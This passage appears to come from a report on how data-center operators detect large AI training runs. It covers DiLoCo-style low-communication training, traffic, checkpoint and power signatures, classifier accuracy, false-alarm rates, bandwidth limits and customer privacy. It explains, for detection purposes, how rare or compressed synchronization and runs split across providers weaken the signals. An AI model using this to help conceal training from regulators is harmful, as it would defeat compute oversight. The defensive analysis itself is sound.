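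Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate answers that could train other models equally well, whereas the European Commission counts it unless the answers are public. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. If the example model had taken 5.4 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, a month of rollouts would add about 1.5 × 10^23, or less than 3%.

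The operator's estimate depends less on the choice of definition than on the assumed utilization. In 30 days, the 512 training GPUs would perform about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, or 6.1 × 10^23 with rollouts included. An operator that applied the usual 40% utilization to all 2,048 GPUs would report 2.1 × 10^24, about 3.5 times the total with rollouts, because the generating GPUs in this example reach only about 4% of their peak arithmetic rate. The operator should therefore use the weight transfers to identify the two pools and estimate each one separately.

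## Recognizing training that synchronizes rarely

Copies of a model in training have to synchronize their weights, but not at every step. In low-communication training, each copy trains separately for tens or hundreds of steps between synchronizations. The bursts of gradient traffic that normally identify training then become rare, or small enough to miss.

### Why developers synchronize less often

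*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two groups that might train this way: large cloud companies that split a run among distant clusters, and communities that train a model together over the internet.

Electricity is a major reason for the cloud companies to split a training run across sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that a run needing 10 gigawatts could use ten one-gigawatt sites, which are easier to supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that much of the compute in such a run would probably go to synthetic data and rollouts, which are easier to spread out than pretraining.

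Links between sites are much slower than links within them. Suppose the customer split the example job between two sites joined by a 5-gigabit link. Each site would send 140 GB per synchronization, which would take 224 seconds. If the sites synchronized after every ten-second step, the job would run more than 20 times slower. Synchronizing every 500 steps would add less than 5% to the training time.

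Hardware failures are another reason to synchronize rarely. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated jobs on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. An ordinary job that could continue on fewer chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for a job divided into eight independent groups. The groups can also use different generations of chips. A customer may have good reasons to synchronize rarely even within one data center, so the practice isn't a sign of concealment.

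### How DiLoCo works

Many current methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. It divides the GPUs into groups, which later work calls learners. Each round has five steps:

1. All *M* learners start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each learner trains on its own part of the data for *H* local steps, using an ordinary update rule such as AdamW (a variant of Adam). Learner *m* ends up with the weights θₘ.
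3. Each learner calculates how far it has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The learners average these differences: Δ = (1/*M*) × ΣΔₘ.
5. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, uses Δ as if it were a gradient to update the shared weights. The next round starts from the result.

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the learners' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of earlier rounds' updates and produces a much better model. In the 2023 experiments, eight learners did as well as ordinary synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

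A learner can contain several replicas that synchronize with each other in every step. If the example job had eight learners, each would have eight replicas on 256 GPUs, and every GPU would still send 7.7 GB of gradients to its counterparts every ten seconds. An analyst would see what looked like eight ordinary training jobs and might not notice that they were training one model. The ten-second bursts disappear only if every learner has a single replica.

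Developers have a reason to use few learners. Epoch AI estimates, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that training with eight learners instead of one hurts the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. Newer versions of the method seem to do better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight learners roughly matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, though 16 learners did slightly worse in some tests.

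### Streaming, quantized and sparse variants

If all 64 replicas of the example job train separately and synchronize every 500 steps, or 83 minutes, their average data-parallel traffic falls 500-fold. But the difference Δₘ has one number for every weight, as a gradient does, so each GPU still sends 8.6 GB at each synchronization. Three kinds of changes reduce or spread out this burst.

*Streaming* divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced this version, which continues training while the data travels. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments and sent one per step, so each weight was synchronized once every 24 steps. Most fragments were about the same size, but the one containing the embedding layer was much larger. An analyst might therefore find a small transfer in every step and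 a larger one in every 24th.

*Quantization* uses fewer bits for each number. In the same study, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error measure by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

*Sparsification* sends only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo in *Covenant-72B*. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes from each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes as 32-bit numbers would take 146 times as many. The learner saves whatever it leaves out and adds most of it to the next round, which is called error feedback.

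The table applies each method to the example job, with 64 separate replicas.

| Method | Time between exchanges | Sent per GPU in each exchange | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 seconds | 8.6 GB | 860 MB/s |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 8.6 GB | 1.7 MB/s |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 83 minutes | 2.2 GB | 0.4 MB/s |
| Streaming, 24 fragments | 10 seconds | 0.36 GB | 36 MB/s |
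| SparseLoCo, every 30 steps | 5 minutes | 0.06 GB | 0.2 MB/s |

In the last row, each GPU receives far more than it sends because it downloads a separate update from each of the 63 other replicas, for a total of 3.8 GB per exchange. An analyst who expected training traffic to be equal in both directions would misread this pattern.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run of this kind with published details. It produced a dense model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or 5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Up to 20 participants contributed at once over ordinary internet links, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) at a time, then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time training. The model did about as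 well on benchmarks as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens.

Other recent runs used smaller models or were only short tests. The table gives operations as six per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 82% of time spent training |
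| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of eight or more B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% of time spent training |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of an H100 cluster's |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five data centers | 7 × 10^20 | 65% of the speed in one data center |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The first two leave out any extra training needed to make up for rare synchronization, and the Orion figure leaves out the 18% of the job's time spent synchronizing.

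*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pluralis run, which lasted 40 days while machines joined and left. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the Orion run as a test of whether the system works at that size. The run stopped after about two days to save money. The company 0G gives a larger figure for DiLoCoX, 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a general training framework rather than a single run. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports a method for mixture-of-experts models in which each machine trains only some of the experts. The method has produced models of up to 9 billion parameters.

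Google's tests are closer to what a large company might do. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization. The technical paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious project would arrange for more bandwidth in advance.

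In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs overall. The compute used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers would struggle to gather enough hardware. The forecast doesn't cover a company that splits a run among its own data centers.

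### What the two-server test found

Sarbakysh and Moskvin included a DiLoCo run in their experiment with two servers and four GPUs. Each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and the two synchronized every 500 steps. Total traffic between them fell from over 10 TB in the ordinary run to about 100 GB. The ordinary run sent a steady 2 GB a second, while the DiLoCo run sent nothing between occasional peaks of 0.15 to 0.20 GB a second. These peaks were still more than 10,000 times the inference service's 10 KB a second, and the proposed alert at 1 MB a second easily caught them.

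The link could have carried an exchange in a few seconds, so the height of the peaks depends on how the monitor averages them. If the figures are five-minute averages, like most in the study, each peak represents 45 to 60 GB and the run had only about two exchanges, too few to show a regular period. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, which is less sensitive to the timing of readings.

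The test shows that basic DiLoCo stands out when there is very little other traffic. The test didn't include streaming or compression, and peaks of 0.2 GB a second would not be noticeable in the traffic of an inference service like DeepSeek's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge they don't know whether a dangerous training run could use substantially less traffic than theirs.

### Signatures that remain

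Rare synchronization doesn't reduce the traffic within a replica. In the 64-learner version of the example job, each GPU in a middle pipeline stage still sends 8.6 GB of pipeline transfers per step, so its total traffic on the fabric only halves. An algorithm that groups GPUs from one minute of flow records would identify 64 separate jobs of 32 GPUs each, and the two-way pipeline traffic would suggest that all of them were training.

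The analyst needs flow records covering several hours to discover that the replicas are training the same model. These records would show the same GPUs in different replicas exchanging 8.6 GB every 83 minutes. Port counters are less useful because the exchange would add only about 3% to the pipeline traffic in a five-minute reading.

Traffic within a replica can shrink too. Orion-100B placed each of its 16 pipeline stages on a GPU in a different location and compressed the activations passing between them from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. Avraham and colleagues reduced this traffic about 100-fold. Both systems were about a third less efficient than training in one data center, so a customer with fast links has little reason to use them.

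Storage records may become more informative. After local training, every learner has different weights and optimizer state, and the system of Douillard, Rush and colleagues saves each learner's copy in a separate directory. With eight learners, the example job would write 7.8 TB per checkpoint instead of 980 GB. An analyst who took the 7.8 TB for a single copy would estimate 560 billion parameters, but eight equally sized sets of files would reveal the number of learners.

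The scheduler's log would still show many GPUs reserved for the same months, but restarts would look different. With eight learners, one failure stops only 32 of the 256 servers. The failed learner then copies the weights and optimizer state from another learner. After a repair, the operator could look for that transfer, which is about three times the size of the weights, or at least 420 GB here.

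None of these records may be enough when the learners are in different companies' data centers. In Covenant-72B, a complete replica fit on one server, so a participant needed no traffic between servers while it trained. The participants exchanged updates through cloud storage and had no direct connections to each other. By the compression arithmetic above, each uploaded about 2 GB and downloaded up to 37 GB every 21 minutes. (Downloading 37 GB in 70 seconds takes more than the 500 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues give as each node's limit, so the limit may apply to each GPU.)

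An operator that hosted one participant would have seen a busy server with regular transfers to and from outside storage. That server performed about 3 × 10^22 operations, well below the European Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models, although the whole run was well above it. Someone would have to combine all the operators' records to estimate the total.

### Fixed bandwidth limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB a second is a threshold for triggering an alert. If it were a hard limit on traffic between servers, the example job could not run even with rare synchronization, because the pipeline transfers for a single step would take 19 hours. Covenant-72B had no pipeline transfers, but at that speed it would have taken ten hours to download 37 GB for every 20 minutes of training.

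Lucid Computing's proposed limit of 125 MB a second per rack is looser. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training downloaded about 30 MB a second on average, so the limit would have slowed the training only slightly. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest.

Its main target is a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for a leading model. Even at 8 bytes per parameter, training one would take about 480 TB of memory for each replica. Each replica would need 36 racks, so its heavy internal traffic would have to cross the limited links. Lucid Computing estimates, with AI assistance, that training would take at least 350 times as long. Compressed pipeline transfers could reduce this slowdown, so the design also sends inference requests to racks at random, which makes it hard for one pipeline stage to reach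 the next.

Regulators who set a bandwidth limit have to assume how large a model it must stop, and they would have to revise the limit as compression improves. For detection, hourly and daily totals for each pair of machines are more useful than a single maximum rate, because rare exchanges can move a lot of data in total while barely raising the average rate.

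## Combining the records into a verdict

Few of these signs are conclusive alone, but an analyst can reach a fairly confident verdict by combining the records. Customers' bills are a sensible place to start, because they take the least work to check and let the operator rule out most customers as too small to be running a large training job.

### A decision procedure

Suppose the operator rents out only H100s and wants to know whether any customer is using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

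1. Filter by GPUs and duration. Even at full 8-bit speed, H100s need 1.4 million GPU-hours to perform 10^25 operations. The operator can set aside any customer who used less, unless the customer may be splitting a run between providers. The example job uses 4.4 million GPU-hours in 90 days, so it stays on the list.
2. Test for traffic between replicas. Flow records show which servers exchange data, and the scheduler's log shows whether they start and stop together. Heim and colleagues add that the network's layout shows which servers are able to communicate at all. If groups of servers exchange nothing during the whole period, no model can have received more compute than one group could supply. In the example job, traffic links all 256 servers.
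3. Check the rhythm. Port counters read every second can show whether the same volume recurs at a fixed interval, in both directions, day and night. In the example job, each GPU sends 8.6 GB of gradients every ten seconds.
4. Look for checkpoints and weight transfers. Regular writes of 980 GB support the case for training. Repeated one-way transfers of 140 GB to a second group of GPUs suggest reinforcement learning, and a single 140 GB read at the start suggests fine-tuning.
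5. Estimate the compute. At 40% utilization, the example job would perform 6.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is under the threshold. If it used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25. Counting the steps and the tokens in each one resolves the question, because it gives a total just over half the threshold.
6. Compare the result with what the customer declared. If the customer said it was pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model, the records agree. If it said it was running a chatbot, the operator should ask for an explanation.

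A missing sign counts as evidence only if the records could have shown it. For example, a flat line in five-minute port readings isn't evidence against training. The analyst should therefore note which tests the available records allowed and include "undetermined" among the possible verdicts.

An analyst can sometimes answer the main question without classifying every workload. Suppose a customer used 4.4 million GPU-hours and the analyst can confirm that 3.5 million went to inference. The remaining 0.9 million could perform at most 6.4 × 10^24 operations, so the customer can't have reached the threshold on this operator's machines alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same approach for treaties, in which a data center accounts for its chips' activities until too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

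### Signals by type of workload

The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of workload when it runs on many servers.

| Workload | Traffic between replicas | Rhythm | Large writes to storage | Model reads and weight transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Same volume every step | Fixed, usually seconds | Full checkpoints at regular intervals | No finished model at the first start |
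| Full fine-tuning | Same as pretraining | Same as pretraining | Full checkpoints, often only a few | Finished weights, once |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Very little | Fixed but faint | A few gigabytes or less | Finished weights, once |
| Reinforcement learning | Heavy within the training pool | Minutes, often irregular | Full checkpoints from the training pool | One-way transfers after updates |
| Low-communication training | Rare or small | Often minutes to hours | One set of files per learner | Copies to learners that have failed |
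| Inference for users | Little, or one-way KV caches | Follows the users' day | Logs, sometimes KV caches | When servers start or versions change |
| Batch inference | Little, unless caches are shared | Steady, sometimes periodic | Finished outputs | When the job starts |
| Scientific simulation | Heavy, often every step | Fixed | Saved state at regular intervals | None |

Judging a workload by several signs together is safer than relying on one, because different workloads can share a sign. For example, expert-parallel inference can send more data over the network than pretraining, but it doesn't need to write full checkpoints.

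### How accurate classifiers are

A machine-learning classifier could automate part of this work. No published study appears to have tested one on these operator records, so the closest evidence comes from measurements of the GPUs themselves.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs to identify training. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the GPU's connection to the server. Rahman and Tajdari read them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labeled each 30-second window as training or not.

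The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. It was also more than 99% accurate on each GPU model after training only on the other eight models. However, no run used more than eight GPUs, and the study included no data from the network between servers. An operator may be unable to read the counters the classifier uses when a customer controls the whole machine.

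Two other studies used electrical measurements, which an operator can take without the customer's help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The weight update was the most recognizable part of training, and every training recording contained at least one. The example job's steps last ten seconds, so about half of five-second recordings would contain no weight update.

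*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for the training cycle in a whole facility's power draw. The algorithm follows the cycle as its frequency drifts, which can happen when a slow GPU or a change in temperature alters the step time. It detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The power data were simulated because real measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The search covered cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so an operator would have to widen it to find the example job.

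In all three studies, accuracy fell on some workloads that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

The older 95% figure that Heim and colleagues cite for jobs on an MIT cluster comes from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022). The study used seven GPU sensors to identify the neural network in each job. It didn't test accuracy "in identifying AI training", which is how Ansari describes the result. The labeled jobs were all AI training jobs, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), so there were no inference jobs to distinguish them from. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split their data by GPU instead of by job, so recordings from one job could end up in both the training and the test data, which tends to inflate measured accuracy.

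### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the workloads it flags. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are large training runs, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole workloads:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.989 = 99
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.0306 = 303

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or 25%, are right. The study reports that 97.4% of its alarms were right, but 62% of its runs were training, compared with 1% in this example.

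The size filter helps because it removes most of the workloads that could cause false alarms. Suppose billing data reduces the 10,000 workloads to 300, including all 100 training runs. The classifier would then raise about six false alarms, and 94% of its alarms would be right. That figure may be too optimistic, since the other 200 workloads would include large batch-inference jobs and expert-parallel services, which are the hardest to tell from training. If the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the 200, only 62% of its alarms would be right.

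A second test can help as much as the filter, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. The table assumes that the second test also detects 98.9% of training runs and that the operator acts only when both tests raise an alarm.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no size filter | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| One test after the size filter | 99 | 6 | 94% |
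| The same, with a 30% false-positive rate | 99 | 60 | 62% |
| Two independent tests, no size filter | 98 | 9 | 91% |
| Two tests, but the second rejects only half the false alarms | 98 | 151 | 39% |

Network rhythm and power rhythm both come from the same cycle of computation and communication, so they are not independent evidence of training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that batch inference and prefill-only servers may have a similar cycle. Both tests could therefore misclassify these workloads as training. Checkpoint writes are a better second test, because an inference service has no training state to save.

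Repeated measurements can also reduce false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues gave each five-minute window a value *p*, the share of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high (counting the new window itself among them). They converted it into

*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

and multiplied the *e* values as the day went on. In a facility without a large training run, *e* averages about 1, so the product should rarely become large. The system raised an alarm when it passed 1,000. Two windows that each scored higher than all 5,000 training-free ones would be enough, since each has an *e* of about 35. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the system raised three false alarms, or 0.15%.

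At that rate, the 9,900 workloads above would produce about 15 false alarms instead of 303. But repetition only removes errors that vary from one window to the next, and a batch-inference job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in later ones too.

The operator can also change how certain the classifier must be before it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for hidden training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want fewer, to avoid wrongly accusing customers. In this example, if the classifier still found 99 of the 100 runs, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.11% for nine out of ten alarms to be correct without a size filter or a second test.

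### Whether existing data is enough

Heim and colleagues think operators can probably classify large-scale pretraining and inference with data they already have. Ansari rates workload classification as "currently deployable" where customers cooperate, and as needing more engineering where they don't. But Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads from measurements such as power draw is likely to be difficult, although temporary access to the code would help by providing correctly labeled examples.

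Much of this disagreement is about who might be hiding a training run. Scher and Thiergart consider a government with large resources that controls its own data centers. Heim and colleagues are mostly concerned with companies that rent machines from someone else and can't alter the operator's bills or network switch counters. For an ordinary commercial customer, the more optimistic view seems right, at least for large synchronous runs. The evidence for that view is weaker in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where the signs are fainter and the published tests are small.

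Scher and Thiergart also propose re-running part of a declared workload in a data center that both sides trust. The result would be much stronger evidence than traffic patterns, but re-running requires access to the customer's code and data, which the methods described here are meant to avoid.

### Whether training and inference will converge

Ansari expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them in one job. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that signatures depend on the model design, training method and hardware, so operators have to keep updating their classifiers.

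Rahman and Tajdari reply that some differences can't disappear, because training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as reading it in inference. This is true but of limited help, because an operator usually doesn't know how many tokens a customer processed, and a training job can use the same power as an inference service that processes three times as many tokens.

The need to synchronize is a better reply because it remains no matter how much inference a job includes. If the exchanges become rare or small, though, the operator is less certain of finding them.

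Distinguishing training from inference may matter less, even if operators can still do it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that rules focused on training because training compute was, for a time, the source of capability. If models gain more of their ability from long reasoning during inference, even a perfect training detector would miss part of what regulators care about. Better network records can't solve that problem, but an operator could report total compute along with its estimate for training.

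### What the records reveal about customers

The same flow records that identify training can reveal how a customer designs its models. In the example job, they would show the parallelism layout, the step time and roughly how many parameters the model has. AI companies often keep such details secret, and some cloud companies develop competing models.

Encryption doesn't remove the risk, because the analysis uses sizes and times instead of contents. *FLINT* (2026) describes a way to infer the type of neural network used in federated learning from 5G radio signals, without reading any packets. Those models are far smaller than the ones discussed here.

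Rahman and Tajdari answer the privacy objection by noting that their counters don't expose weights, training data or settings. That answer is reasonable for coarse GPU readings but less convincing for detailed flow records. Heim and colleagues caution that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data. They recommend that contracts state which records the operator collects, how long it keeps them and what it may use them for.

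Another response is to rely on the customer's word. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in training certain large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The industry group i2Coalition argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to meet this requirement by relying on customers' certifications. BSA, which represents software companies, supported customer checks if they focused on the most capable models.

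The operator can't detect a false certification from the certification alone, although a specific declaration reduces how much it needs to examine. Applying the size filter first protects most customers' privacy because the operator never has to analyze their traffic in detail. For the remaining customers, the operator could delete the detailed records after reaching a verdict and report only the kind of workload and a range for its compute.

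Confidential computing could eventually reduce the need for such records. It uses protected hardware to let a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the job's code or data. Heim and colleagues caution that developers haven't yet fully validated these methods in production.

### The missing test

The best way to resolve much of the dispute over feasibility would be to test the whole procedure on labeled network, scheduler and storage records from production clusters that run both training and inference. No such dataset appears to be public. The labeled MIT data covers training jobs on one cluster, the recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp come from one GPU, and LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter ran on platforms that their operators already knew were used for training.

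An operator could collect some labels by running known workloads itself, as Heim and colleagues suggest. But they note that researchers who generate their own data tend to use standard software on a few kinds of hardware, so a classifier trained on that data may do worse on real customers' jobs. Customers could label their own jobs instead, but the operator would have to check a sample, because false labels would train the classifier to misclassify jobs.

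The test should put all of a customer's jobs in either the classifier's training data or its test data. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognize a customer's habits instead of recognizing training. The test should also include many difficult cases, such as expert-parallel inference, batch jobs with a regular rhythm, reinforcement learning and simulations, and report the error rate for each separately.

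The test set would also have to be large. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent non-training workloads, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 such workloads with no false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's study had 537 non-training runs, many of them repeats of the same few dozen workloads.
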